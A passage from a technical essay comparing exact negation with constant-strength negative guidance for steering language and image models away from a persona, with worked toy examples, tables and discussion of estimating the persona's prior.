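Two sets of weights give the same distribution exactly when one set is a constant multiple of the other, since the normaliser removes the constant. Dividing exact negation's weight, p(x)(1−q(x)), by negative guidance's weight, p(x)/q(x)^γ, cancels p(x) and leaves

q(x)^γ (1−q(x)).

The targets therefore agree if and only if this expression has the same value for every output the base model can produce. They cannot agree if any of these outputs has a posterior q of exactly 0 or 1. At q = 1, exact negation removes an output that negative guidance keeps, and at q = 0, negative guidance gives the output infinite weight.

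For posteriors strictly between 0 and 1, take the logarithm, γ ln q + ln(1−q). Its first derivative with respect to q is γ/q − 1/(1−q), and its second derivative is

−γ/q² − 1/(1−q)².

Both terms are negative, so the curve is strictly concave. It rises to a single peak and then falls, so a horizontal line crosses it at most twice. If the expression is constant over all outputs, q can therefore take at most two values.

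If q takes only one value, that value must be π, because the average of q over the base distribution is π. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the persona has the same distribution as the base model, and both methods return that distribution.

If q takes two values, a and b with a < b, some γ always makes the methods identical. Setting γ ln a + ln(1−a) equal to γ ln b + ln(1−b) and solving gives

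γ = ln[(1−a)/(1−b)] / ln(b/a).

Both logarithms are positive, so γ is too. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, each logarithm is ln 9 and γ = 1, as in the example. γ is also 1 whenever a and b add up to 1.

The converse holds because a posterior with only two values divides the outputs into two groups, and both methods change only the balance between the groups. That balance is a single number, and γ can set it to any value needed. Within each group the likelihood ratio is constant, so the persona produces the group's outputs in the same proportions as the base model. A villain meets this condition if he makes threats more often than other people, but his threats are a fair sample of everyone's threats and his other lines are a fair sample of everyone's other lines. He no longer meets it if he also favors some threats over others.

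With three or more distinct posteriors, no γ makes the two distributions equal. The villain from the earlier table has posteriors of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.02, and each pair of lines requires a different γ.

| Pair with the correct ratio | γ | Threat | Joke | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and joke | 0.723 | 0.0228 | 0.1542 | 0.8230 |
| Threat and apology | 0.431 | 0.0591 | 0.2171 | 0.7238 |
| Joke and apology | 0.053 | 0.1750 | 0.2931 | 0.5319 |
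| Exact negation | n/a | 0.0500 | 0.3375 | 0.6125 |

The shape of the curve determines the direction of each error. Relative to the matched pair, an output is too rare if its posterior lies between the pair's two posteriors, as with the joke in the second row, and too common if its posterior lies outside that range, as with the apology in the first row and the threat in the third.

Adding a second strength setting, λ, doesn't remove the two-value limit. For powered exact negation, the expression becomes q^γ(1−q)^λ, whose logarithm is also strictly concave. The matching γ is λ times the value above. *ContrastiveCFG* (2024) sets out the two targets for image models with the same exponent on 1/q and on 1−q. These targets agree only if q is constant or its two values add up to 1.

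The theorem also bears on the assumption behind constant-strength guidance, which Koulischer and colleagues traced to a product of powers. If negative guidance returned the right distribution for the persona's absence, the base distribution would have to be proportional to

p(x|not P)^(1/(1+γ)) × p(x|P)^(γ/(1+γ)).

But the base distribution is also the weighted sum π p(x|P) + (1−π) p(x|not P). By the theorem, a distribution can equal both this sum and the product only if the ratio p(x|P)/p(x|not P) takes at most two values.

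Few real personas meet the condition. Takagi and Sugiyama distinguish deterministic rules from semantic concepts. A deterministic rule, such as a ban on certain words, gives only two posteriors, but they are 0 and 1, where negative guidance breaks down. The posterior for a semantic concept, they write, "varies smoothly" with the output, so it takes infinitely many values.

### Where the curves touch

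The peak of q^γ(1−q) lies where its derivative is zero, at q = γ/(1+γ). Its height there is γ^γ/(1+γ)^(1+γ), which gives an inequality for every q between 0 and 1:

1−q ≤ [γ^γ/(1+γ)^(1+γ)] q^(−γ),

with equality only at q = γ/(1+γ). For γ = 1 it reads 1−q ≤ 1/(4q), which is a rearrangement of (2q−1)² ≥ 0.

| Posterior q | Exact negation, 1−q | Negative guidance, 1/(4q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 12.5 |
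| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.3125 |

The curves are tangent at q = 1/2, and negative guidance's curve is higher everywhere else. Exact negation subtracts the log-ratio with a strength equal to the posterior odds, so a fixed γ has the right local slope only where those odds equal γ. It is too weak for outputs with higher odds and too strong for outputs with lower odds.

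The two methods nearly agree when every output's posterior q is close to the point of contact. The ratio of an output's two probabilities is proportional to q^γ(1−q). Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, this ratio can't be above 1 for every output or below 1 for every output. So if the largest value of q^γ(1−q) is k times the smallest, no output's two probabilities differ by more than a factor of k. With γ = 1 and every q between 0.4 and 0.6, k is at most 0.25/0.24, so the probabilities differ by at most about 4%.

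### Approximate agreement

**Weak evidence.** If the persona hardly changes the probability of any output, every r(x) is close to 1 and every posterior is close to π. The right strength is then the prior odds, γ = π/(1−π). For a persona with a prior of 0.2, this is 0.25. If every likelihood ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, the two methods' probabilities differ by less than 0.2%, by the bound above. Koulischer and colleagues start their image sampler with a strength equal to the prior odds times an adjustable constant, because noise at first hides all evidence about the persona. Keeping the strength at that value gives ordinary negative guidance, which they describe as the zeroth-order approximation to their rule.

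The approximation fails when the evidence is strong. Exact negation multiplies the weight of the villain's threat by 0.25 relative to a line whose likelihood ratio is 1, while negative guidance at γ = 0.25 multiplies it by 0.71. Most personas that people want to remove are easy to recognise, so the evidence for them is strong. For text, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long passage can give strong evidence even if each token gives little.

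In Takagi and Sugiyama's test with twelve bell curves, the average posterior without guidance was 0.253, which would give a weak-evidence strength of about 0.34. But a sampler using the true score for the nine permitted curves reduced the average posterior to 0.012, so most permitted outputs were easy to tell from forbidden ones. Even at a strength of 0.5, constant guidance nearly tripled the distance from the correct distribution.

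**A near-perfect classifier.** Suppose every output from the persona has the same posterior close to 1, and every clean output has the same posterior close to 0. This is a two-value case, so one γ matches exact negation exactly, but other strengths give nearly the same result. For example, let a fifth of the base model's outputs have a posterior of 0.99 and the rest a posterior of 0.0001. The first group makes up 0.25% of outputs after exact negation and 0.0025% after negative guidance with γ = 1. Both methods keep the clean outputs in their original proportions to one another.

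The premise that all clean outputs share one posterior fails here. Koulischer and colleagues estimate the posterior by comparing a model trained only on the unwanted class with a general one. A model that can only draw cats may be badly wrong about a truck, while the general model can handle both. The estimated posterior therefore falls much faster for a clean image than it rises for a forbidden one, and they found it useful to shrink each update to about a fifth of its size. How far the posterior falls depends on how badly the cat model fits the image, so a truck and a dog may end up with different posteriors. Negative guidance magnifies such differences among small posteriors, even though they have almost no effect under exact negation.

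The classifier can also be far from perfect. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that the absence of a concept described in free text isn't a single coherent class, and that the estimated posterior often stays at moderate confidence. The true posterior could be sharper than the estimate, if the concept is definite enough to have a true posterior.

**A persona that is nearly always present.** Another form of exact negation's weight shows when a power of a likelihood ratio can replace it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the weight for powered exact negation as

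(1 + cR)^(−λ),

where R is the undesired density divided by the desired one and c is the ratio of their priors. If the desired density is that of the persona's absence, cR is the posterior odds. When the odds are large, the 1 hardly matters and the weight is close to (cR)^(−λ). This is the weight that negative guidance uses when its baseline is the persona's absence. At λ = γ = 1, the two weights differ by a factor of q, so if every posterior is above 0.9, the resulting probabilities differ by at most 11%.

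This premise fails for real models because some of their outputs are clean. One of Koulischer and colleagues' test prompts asks for an English breakfast, which will very probably include an egg. If the goal is to avoid "egg", most images may have large odds of containing one, but an image without an egg has small odds. That image's exact-negation weight stays close to 1, while the power of the ratio can be enormous.

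As their respective strengths λ and γ grow, powered exact negation and negative guidance both concentrate on the output with the lowest posterior. On a finite set with only one such output, they have the same limit but approach it at very different rates. In the villain's table, raising γ by 1 divides the ratio of jokes to apologies by 5, while λ must rise by about 19 to do the same.

Images effectively form a continuous set, where there may be no lowest posterior. For the two bell curves at 2 and −2, the posterior keeps falling farther to the left. Negative guidance peaks at about −66 when γ = 16. Powered exact negation peaks at −2.02 when λ = 16, and at only −2.34 even when λ = 1,000. Texts of limited length form a finite set, but there are so many of them that the lowest posteriors are likely to be almost equal. Separating them would require an extreme strength, and a model that did so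 would always write the same text.

### Correcting negative guidance by rejection

The tangency inequality also provides a way to turn samples from negative guidance into samples from exact negation. The method is rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution and keeps each draw with a probability chosen so that the kept draws follow another. Draw x from negative guidance's target and keep it with probability

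[(1+γ)^(1+γ)/γ^γ] q(x)^γ (1−q(x)).

This never exceeds 1, by the inequality. The kept outputs have probabilities proportional to p(x)q(x)^(−γ) × q(x)^γ(1−q(x)), which simplifies to p(x)(1−q(x)), the target of exact negation. The procedure needs a finite normaliser for negative guidance and the value of the posterior, so the log-ratio alone is not enough.

For γ = 1, the probability of keeping an output is 4q(1−q), so an output with a posterior of q = 0.01 is kept with probability 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 4%. The procedure discards the other 96% of these harmless outputs because negative guidance has made them far too common. It gives the following results for the villain's three lines.

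| Line | Probability under negative guidance | Chance of keeping it | Share of all draws kept | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.0088 | 0.6400 | 0.0057 | 0.0500 |
| Joke | 0.1062 | 0.3600 | 0.0382 | 0.3375 |
| Apology | 0.8850 | 0.0784 | 0.0694 | 0.6125 |

The final column matches exact negation, but the procedure keeps only 11% of its draws. Discarding each of the base model's outputs with probability q(x) is simpler and keeps 80%. In general, the procedure with γ = 1 keeps a share 4(1−π)/E_p[1/q] of its draws, where E_p[1/q] is the average of 1/q over the base distribution. This exceeds the simpler method's share, 1−π, only if that average is below 4. The average is at least 1/π, so the persona's prior π must be above 1/4.

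For the two bell curves, the procedure is impractical at γ = 1, because nearly all draws land around −6, where the posterior is tiny, and only about one in 2.2 million is accepted. Takagi and Sugiyama's practical sampler also starts from negative guidance and corrects towards exact negation, but it reweights a population of partly generated images at each step instead of rejecting finished ones.

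## Where the two diverge

Suppose the novelist's model can give four kinds of reply: plain, blunt, gushing and threatening. The villain's prior is still 0.2. He usually threatens, almost never gushes, and is blunt about as often as anyone else.

| Reply | Everyone else | Villain | Base | Posterior q | Negative guidance, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.040 | 0.270 |
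| Blunt | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.031 |
| Gushing | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.696 |
| Threatening | 0.010 | 0.599 | 0.128 | 0.937 | 0.003 |

The "everyone else" column is also the result of exact negation, which cuts threats from 13% to 1% and makes plain and gushing replies slightly more common. Negative guidance cuts threats further, to 0.3%, but also raises gushing replies from 8% to 70%. The total variation distance from exact negation is 0.60 for negative guidance, compared with only 0.12 for the unmodified model.

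Gushing replies make up most of the output under negative guidance only because the villain would almost never give one. If he gushed one time in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, and threatened slightly less often to compensate, their share would be 19%. If he gushed one time in ten thousand, it would be 96%. Exact negation gives 10% in all three cases, because everyone else's behavior doesn't change. Negative guidance therefore depends heavily on a tiny probability that the model has had little evidence to estimate.

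### Low, middle and high posteriors

We can compare the rules by scaling each one's weights to equal 1 for an output with a likelihood ratio of 1. Before normalisation, exact negation then multiplies an output's base probability by (1−q)/(1−π), and negative guidance multiplies it by (π/q)^γ.

| Reply | Posterior q | Exact negation's multiplier | Negative guidance's multiplier, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
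| Gushing | 0.0025 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Plain | 0.040 | 1.20 | 5.0 |
| Blunt | 0.205 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Threatening | 0.937 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Exact negation's multiplier is nearly flat at low posteriors and cannot exceed 1.25 here, so plain and gushing replies get almost the same treatment. Negative guidance's multiplier has no upper limit, and it is 16 times as large for gushing replies as for plain ones. Koulischer and colleagues attribute the problem to the change of sign. Guidance towards a prompt should pull harder the further an image is from fitting it, but when the sign is reversed, guidance also pushes harder on images that are already further from the prompt.

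The two rules nearly agree on outputs with middling posteriors. With π = 0.2 and γ = 1, their multipliers are equal at posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8 and differ by at most a factor of 1.6 in between. The blunt reply is at the edge of this range, and both rules leave its weight almost unchanged. Its probability still falls from 29% to 3% under negative guidance, because the gushing reply contributes 6.43 of the four weights' total of 9.24. The rules nearly agree on how probable middling outputs are relative to one another, but these outputs can all become rare if those with low posteriors take most of the probability.

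As the posterior approaches 1, the multiplier falls to zero under exact negation but only to π^γ, which is 0.2 here, under negative guidance. Relative to blunt replies, negative guidance suppresses threats less than exact negation does, producing one threat for every 10 blunt replies rather than one for every 29.

Threats are rarer under negative guidance (0.3%) than under exact negation (1%), mostly because negative guidance produces many more gushing replies. Without gushing replies, and with the other three replies keeping their relative weights, threats would make up 0.97% of the output under negative guidance and 1.1% under exact negation.

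### Tokens that the persona almost never produces

The same thing happens with single tokens in real language models. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Li, Holtzman and colleagues subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to avoid the small model's dull and repetitive text. The large model serves as the base distribution and the small one as the persona. They then searched for the text with the largest difference, which corresponds to negative guidance with a very large γ. In one example, "1961" was a sensible next token, but the meaningless "NetMessage" scored highest because the large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model's probability was about 40,000 times lower.

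They also describe a counterpart to the blunt reply, in which an obviously right token scores lower than bad ones. After "unic", both models assign a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so the difference in log-probability is close to zero.

Sampling with a moderate γ is safer than searching for the largest difference, because the base probability still affects each token's weight. The weight of "NetMessage" is about 0.0001 at γ = 1 but more than 4 at γ = 2, whereas a token with a likelihood ratio of 1 can never have a weight above 1.

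Li and colleagues address this with a plausibility cut-off, which allows only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a positive and a negative prompt, uses the same form of cut-off for the same reason. The cut-off works well against nonsense but can let through a coherent reply such as the gushing one. If the four replies were single tokens, the cut-off would be a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05, and the gushing reply would pass with its base probability of 0.08. A cut-off of one fifth would exclude it, which would return threats to about 1% and remove a reply that everyone else gives one time in ten.

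### Changing the guidance strength

A weaker setting reduces the number of gushing replies but lets more threats through.

| γ | Plain | Blunt | Gushing | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| 0.066 | 0.520 | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| 0.25 | 0.548 | 0.213 | 0.176 | 0.064 |
| 0.74 | 0.408 | 0.071 | 0.511 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.031 | 0.696 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.00001 |
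| Exact negation | 0.600 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Gushing replies have the right probability at γ = 0.066, but at that setting nearly 11% of replies are still threats. Threats reach the right level at about γ = 0.74, where half of all replies are gushing. Blunt replies have the right probability only when γ is below 0.01. Plain replies never reach 60%. Their share peaks at 55%, near γ = 0.27, then falls as gushing replies displace them.

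The best setting by total variation distance is also about 0.066. Its distance from exact negation is 0.098, only slightly better than the unmodified model's 0.120. The earlier example with two bell curves had the same difficulty, since any strength that removed the persona also moved the other curve.

### Longer replies

The gap between the two rules grows with the length of the text, because a text's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. For example, two clean replies of equal length might have average log-ratios of −0.1 and −0.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). The table shows how much each rule favours the second reply over the first, compared with the base distribution.

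| Tokens | Total log-ratios | Negative guidance, γ = 1 | Exact negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 and −0.2 | 1.11 times | 1.02 times |
| 10 | −1 and −2 | 2.7 times | 1.05 times |
| 50 | −5 and −10 | 148 times | 1.001 times |
| 100 | −10 and −20 | 22,000 times | 1.00001 times |

At 100 tokens, the posterior probabilities that the villain wrote the two replies are about 0.000009 and 0.0000000004, so he almost certainly wrote neither. Exact negation changes their relative frequency by less than 0.001%. Negative guidance changes it by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, only because the second reply is even less like something he would write.

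In general, if the average log-ratios are −a and −b per token and the replies have n tokens, negative guidance favours the second by a factor of e^(γ(b−a)n), which grows exponentially. Exact negation's factor is

(1 − πe^(−bn))/(1 − πe^(−an)),

which approaches 1 as n grows. For long texts, the evidence usually makes the posterior close to 0 or 1, and exact negation then acts almost like a filter that keeps or discards each text.

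One could try to compensate by making γ smaller for longer texts. With γ = 0.01, negative guidance favours the second 100-token reply by a factor of only 1.1, but it also barely reduces the probability of the villain's texts. If he is one part of a mixture with a prior of 0.2, no text can have a likelihood ratio above 5, so the multiplier is never below 0.2^0.01, or about 0.98. Because the log-ratio in a mixture has an upper bound but no lower bound, extra length can raise the weights of clean texts without limit but can hardly lower those of the villain's texts.

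The table assumes that the log-ratio per token stays constant, which may not hold for a prompted model. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question in character as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then scored the answers under both the role prompt and a default assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise (minus the log-probability) was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by token 80. G. suggests that the model gradually infers the role from the text. Similarly, a model told to be a villain might adjust to a long polite passage, and the passage's log-ratio would fall more slowly than in the table. The two replies would still diverge, though perhaps by much less than a factor of 22,000.

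### Avoidance and fidelity

The case for exact negation is strongest when the user wants the same model without the villain. The novelist wants the other characters to talk as they did before, and a researcher simulating a population wants the remaining people in their original proportions. A model that gushes 70% of the time is a failure for both of them, no matter how few threats it makes. Someone running a help desk may care much more about threats than about the mix of polite replies, and could reasonably prefer a threat rate of 0.3% to one of 1%.

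In *Contrastive CFG*, Chang, Chung and Ye (2024) argue that, in image generation, negative guidance thoroughly removes images with the unwanted feature, while exact negation keeps outputs within the range of the base distribution. Their toy data set has three clusters. Two contain a single class, and the third mixes that class with the forbidden one. Negative guidance at constant strength cleared one cluster but moved the other two from their original places. Exact negation kept about half of the mixed cluster, including points that could be mistaken for the forbidden class.

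Keeping that half is correct as conditioning, since about half of the mixed cluster belongs to the permitted class. Chang and colleagues object that the user may not want this. Prompts for image models overlap a great deal, so a model that avoids one prompt can produce much the same picture from a similar one.

However, stronger avoidance doesn't require the distortion that negative guidance causes. Powered exact negation with λ = 1.5 gives 62.0% plain, 27.2% blunt, 10.5% gushing and 0.26% threatening replies. It produces slightly fewer threats than negative guidance with γ = 1 and keeps the other three replies close to their proper shares. So if the posterior is available, the four-reply example gives no reason to prefer negative guidance, even for someone who cares mainly about threats. The main advantage of negative guidance is that it needs only the log-ratio.

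Negative guidance also tolerates some errors better than exact negation. If the threat's posterior is estimated at 0.90 instead of 0.937, exact negation leaves 1.6% threats instead of 1.0%, while the figure for negative guidance hardly changes. Exact negation tolerates errors better when the posterior is low. If the gushing reply's posterior is estimated at 0.025 instead of 0.0025, the reply's weight falls by about 2% under exact negation but to a tenth of its value under negative guidance. The rule that handles a poor estimate better therefore depends on whether the errors are in recognising the persona or in judging how unlike the persona a clean output is.

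Avoidance and fidelity also conflict when the persona to avoid is the helpful assistant. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model with a custom prompt as the base and subtracted the log-ratio of the default assistant. In one test, the prompt told the model to answer questions in one field and refuse all others. With Llama-3.1-8B, raising the subtraction strength from 0 to 1 and then 2 increased refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61% and 81%, but reduced acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 73% and 44%. The default assistant rarely refuses anything, so refusals may have become more likely for the same reason that gushing replies do in the example.

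Dong and colleagues' figures show acceptance of legitimate questions falling in all five models they tested, although they describe it as stable or rising. On a separate test of following detailed instructions, a strength of 1 improved every model's accuracy, but increasing it from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy in all of them. A moderate strength can therefore be useful even though the target it implies is not the conditional distribution. Alesiani and colleagues found that constant-strength guidance was slightly better at avoidance on coloured digits but gave worse image quality on photographs of faces.

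Avoidance scores mislead most when the output breaks down. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tested methods that edit a model's weights to make it forget a persona. On one model with an impolite persona, two standard methods scored 74 and 75 out of 100 for forgetting, but only about 1 out of 100 for response quality. The forgetting scores covered just 19 and 3 of the 250 responses, because the rest were too garbled to judge. Their benchmark therefore gives separate scores for forgetting, response quality, general ability and the capacity to play a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful persona. These four scores could still miss the failure in the four-reply example. A model that gushes most of the time can be fluent, capable and respectful, and none of the scores measures how often each kind of acceptable reply occurs.

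## The prior, and what counts as absence

Unlike negative guidance, exact negation needs the prior π. In the four-reply example, someone who knew only the base column and the villain's column could apply negative guidance. To apply exact negation, they would also have to choose π, which sets how much of the villain's column to subtract, because the two columns don't determine it.

### Why two distributions leave the prior open

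Take any trial value t for the prior and solve the mixture equation for everyone else:

g(x) = (p(x) − t p(x|P))/(1−t).

These values always sum to one. If none of them is negative, g is a valid distribution, and mixing a share t of the villain with a share 1−t of g gives back p(x) exactly. Every such t fits the two known distributions equally well. More samples would not determine t, because they only improve the estimates of p(x) and p(x|P), which are the same for every such t.

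The values stay non-negative as long as t p(x|P) ≤ p(x) for every output. The largest prior that meets this condition is the minimum of p(x)/p(x|P) over the outputs the persona can produce. In the four-reply example, this ratio is 5.0 for plain replies, 0.97 for blunt ones, 80 for gushing ones and 0.213 for threats, so π can be at most 0.213. The table shows the result of subtraction for several assumed priors.

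| Assumed prior | Plain | Blunt | Gushing | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.544 | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 (true) | 0.600 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.213 (ceiling) | 0.608 | 0.290 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.3, unclipped | 0.671 | 0.289 | 0.114 | −0.074 |
| 0.3, clipped | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| 0.9, clipped | 0.802 | 0.043 | 0.155 | 0.000 |

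Assuming π = 0.1 when the true prior is 0.2 leaves 7.5% threatening replies instead of the correct 1%. Even an error of 0.01 changes the result, to 1.7% at π = 0.19 and 0.25% at π = 0.21. The posterior odds, which set the guidance strength in a diffusion model, are more sensitive still. For a threat, they are 8 at π = 0.19, 15 at 0.2 and 63 at 0.21.

How far the ceiling lies above the true prior depends on the other speakers. Dividing the mixture equation by p(x|P) gives

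p(x)/p(x|P) = π + (1−π) p(x|not P)/p(x|P).

The ceiling exceeds π by the smallest value of the last term, which here is 0.8 × 0.010/0.599, or 0.013. If everyone else made threats 10% of the time, the ceiling would be 0.33. The ceiling equals the true prior only if the persona produces some output that nobody else does or, with infinitely many outputs, if the last term can get arbitrarily close to zero.

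### Estimating the share from samples

Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. The task is to estimate one part's share of a mixture, given samples from the mixture and from that part. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies it for a detector that has one sample of ordinary cases and another that mixes ordinary cases with unknown novelties. In persona removal, the villain's lines correspond to the ordinary cases and everyone else's lines to the novelties.

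They show that the share is not identifiable without further assumptions, then choose the decomposition that gives novelties the smallest share that can explain the data. This decomposition is unique as long as the two distributions differ. For the villain, it amounts to setting π to the ceiling. Everyone else's true distribution could be split into 1.7% villain and 98.3% something that never threatens, and the ceiling assigns that 1.7% to the villain. The distribution left for everyone else then contains no threats, not even the ones that other characters would have made.

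An upper bound on the persona's share, π, is easy to estimate from samples. For any set of outputs A, the mixture gives p(A) ≥ π p(A|P), so π is at most p(A)/p(A|P). If 599 of 1,000 villain replies and 128 of 1,000 base replies are threats, the villain's share is at most about 0.21, plus a margin for sampling error.

There is no matching lower bound. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee a useful upper limit on the share of novelties. For personas, this means samples can show that the villain accounts for at most a fifth of the output, but not that he accounts for any of it. One in a million of his lines might be of a kind that the base model never produces. His largest possible share would then be zero, and an ordinary sample would not reveal this. The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of possible outputs, such as texts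 of limited length, but there are so many possible texts that this exception is unlikely to help much in practice.

Language models output exact probabilities, so a program can compute p/p(·|P) for every possible next token and take the minimum. Finding the minimum over whole texts would require searching an enormous number of them. The ceiling for texts is never higher than the ceiling for their first token, because the first token's ratio is an average of the ratios of all the texts that begin with it.

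### What a classifier has to be told

Takagi and Sugiyama train a classifier to estimate the posterior, but their method still requires π. They use positive-unlabeled learning, which trains on positive examples, such as the villain's lines, and unlabeled examples, such as the base model's lines. Ordinary training would average a loss over the villain's lines with weight π and over everyone else's lines with weight 1−π. Since nobody has a sample of everyone else's lines, Takagi and Sugiyama replace (1−π) p(x|not P) with p(x) − π p(x|P). The second term then becomes the average loss over base samples minus π times the average loss over the villain's samples.

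The user therefore has to supply π, which Takagi and Sugiyama's method assumes is "known or estimable from domain knowledge". With the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible classifier returns the assumed prior times r(x). If the assumed prior is 0.1, the classifier gives a threat a posterior of 0.47 instead of 0.94, and nothing in the training indicates a mistake. An assumed prior above the ceiling causes a visible problem, because the loss on threats then falls without limit as the classifier's output approaches 1.

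The domain knowledge needed to set the prior may be hard to get. Suppose someone reads a large sample of base replies, finds that 12.8% are threats, and uses that figure as the prior. Exact negation then leaves 5.9% threats. The 12.8% prior is too low because the villain does not threaten every time. Correcting it requires knowing how often everyone else threatens, which is part of what exact negation is supposed to find.

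If the model judged its own outputs well, one could also get the prior by averaging its judgments, because the average of the true posterior over base outputs equals π. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked language models whether a text contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The largest model agreed with an automatic toxicity rater on 87% of texts, averaged over six attributes. But they had tuned the cut-off between yes and no on separate examples, so this shows that the model can sort texts, not that its probabilities are right on average. They also asked only about the text, and π concerns the speaker.

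### Negative probabilities

With an assumed prior of 0.3, the formula gives threats a probability of −0.074. The result is negative because the posterior, 0.3 times the likelihood ratio for threats, is 1.41, which is greater than 1. The usual fix is clipping, which sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest. This has the same effect as capping the posterior at 1.

Clipping returns a valid distribution, but it doesn't fit the assumed mixture. Mixing 30% villain back into the clipped result produces threats 18% of the time, whereas the base model produces them 12.8% of the time. Clipping therefore hides that the assumed prior is impossible.

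The result may still be usable. In the example, the clipped distribution for an assumed prior of 0.3 has a total variation distance of 0.03 from the correct one, compared with 0.07 for an assumed prior of 0.1, so guessing too high does less harm than guessing too low by the same amount. A much higher guess starts to remove ordinary lines. At 0.9, blunt replies fall from 29% to 4%, even though the villain gives them only slightly more often than anyone else.

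In diffusion models, developers often cap the posterior odds instead, which weakens the push away from unwanted content where that content is most probable. Choi and colleagues tried several caps on an odds-based sampler, using prompts designed to make an image model draw nudity. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 raised the attack success rate on all three sets of prompts, and on one set it rose from 14% to 39%.

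### When the persona prompt is not part of the mixture

All of this assumes that p(x|P) is one part of the base distribution, but a prompt that asks for the persona may produce something else. Suppose a model told to be a villain opens with "As a villain, I..." in 5% of its replies, and threatens 5 percentage points less often to compensate. The base model opens that way once in 10,000 replies, because its villains don't usually announce themselves. The ceiling on the prior drops to 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002. At that prior, exact negation hardly changes anything and leaves 12.7% threats, even though villains account for a fifth of the base model's output.

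Clipping helps in this case. Keeping the prior at 0.2 and setting the announcement's negative probability to zero leaves threats at 2.2%. A ceiling far below any plausible prior is therefore a sign that the prompt has produced a caricature, and is a poor estimate of how common the persona is.

Image generation has a similar problem when the negative prompt describes more than the base prompt allows. If the base prompt asks for a café at night and the negative prompt says only "Van Gogh", the persona distribution includes sunflowers and portraits, which the base distribution almost never contains. The relevant part of the mixture is cafés in Van Gogh's style. Choi and colleagues point out that the sampler of Koulischer and colleagues uses the broader distribution in place of this part when the user also gives a positive prompt, and they blame this for the limited gains they saw. Takagi and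 Sugiyama avoid the mismatch by adding "in the style of Van Gogh" to the café prompt.

### Four things a user might mean

"Don't be a villain" can mean at least four things. The user may want the persona to be absent, its behaviour to be absent, or the opposite persona to be present, or they may just put "not a villain" in the prompt and accept whatever follows.

An ordinary rude speaker, who is unpleasant but not a villain, shows how these differ. Suppose he produces 10% of the base model's replies. He is blunt 72% of the time, plain 20% and threatening 8%, and he never gushes. He then makes all the threats that the villain doesn't.

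| Request | Rude speaker's share | Villain's share | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Persona absent | 12.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Threats absent | 10.5% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Opposite persona present | 0% | 0% | Set by that persona |
| Prompt says "not a villain" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

**The persona is absent.** Conditioning on this is exact negation. The rude speaker keeps all his lines, including his threats, and his share rises only because the villain's share is removed.

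**The behaviour is absent.** Discarding every threat, whoever makes it, removes 8% of the rude speaker's lines. The villain still gives 9% of the replies, speaking politely or bluntly. If the user also counts bluntness as villainous, the rude speaker's share falls to 3.4%, almost the same as the villain's 3.5%. A help desk may want to define absence this way, since a customer who receives a threat doesn't care which character made it.

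**The opposite persona is present.** If the user asks for a hero, this excludes the rude speaker and everyone else who is not a hero. Negative guidance can have a similar effect even when no one mentions a hero. At γ = 1 it cuts the villain's share from 20% to 2.2% and the rude speaker's from 10% to 1.9%, because most of the output is now gushing replies, which the rude speaker never gives.

When the prompt says "not a villain", what happens to the rude speaker depends on how the model continues text containing those words, so no formula determines it.

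### Is the absence of a concept a class?

Choi and colleagues accept the odds rule of Koulischer and colleagues for a fixed set of labels, such as the categories of an image collection. They object that for a fuzzy concept described in free text, the complement is "not a well-defined alternative class", and any posterior has what they call a normalisation ambiguity.

A stated mixture defines the complement. Given p(x), p(x|P) and an admissible π, subtracting πp(x|P) from p(x) and renormalizing gives the distribution of everything else, so nobody has to describe "not Van Gogh" or collect examples of it. Takagi and Sugiyama use this subtraction to derive their classifier. The complement also doesn't need to be coherent. For example, "everyone except the villain" includes teachers, trolls and rude speakers.

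This answers the objection about definition, but much of the practical difficulty remains. The ambiguity that Choi and colleagues describe is largely the unknown π. A vague concept also makes p(x|P) vague. For example, people have to decide whether a boxing match is violent before they can subtract violence, and two people who decide differently will get different complements.

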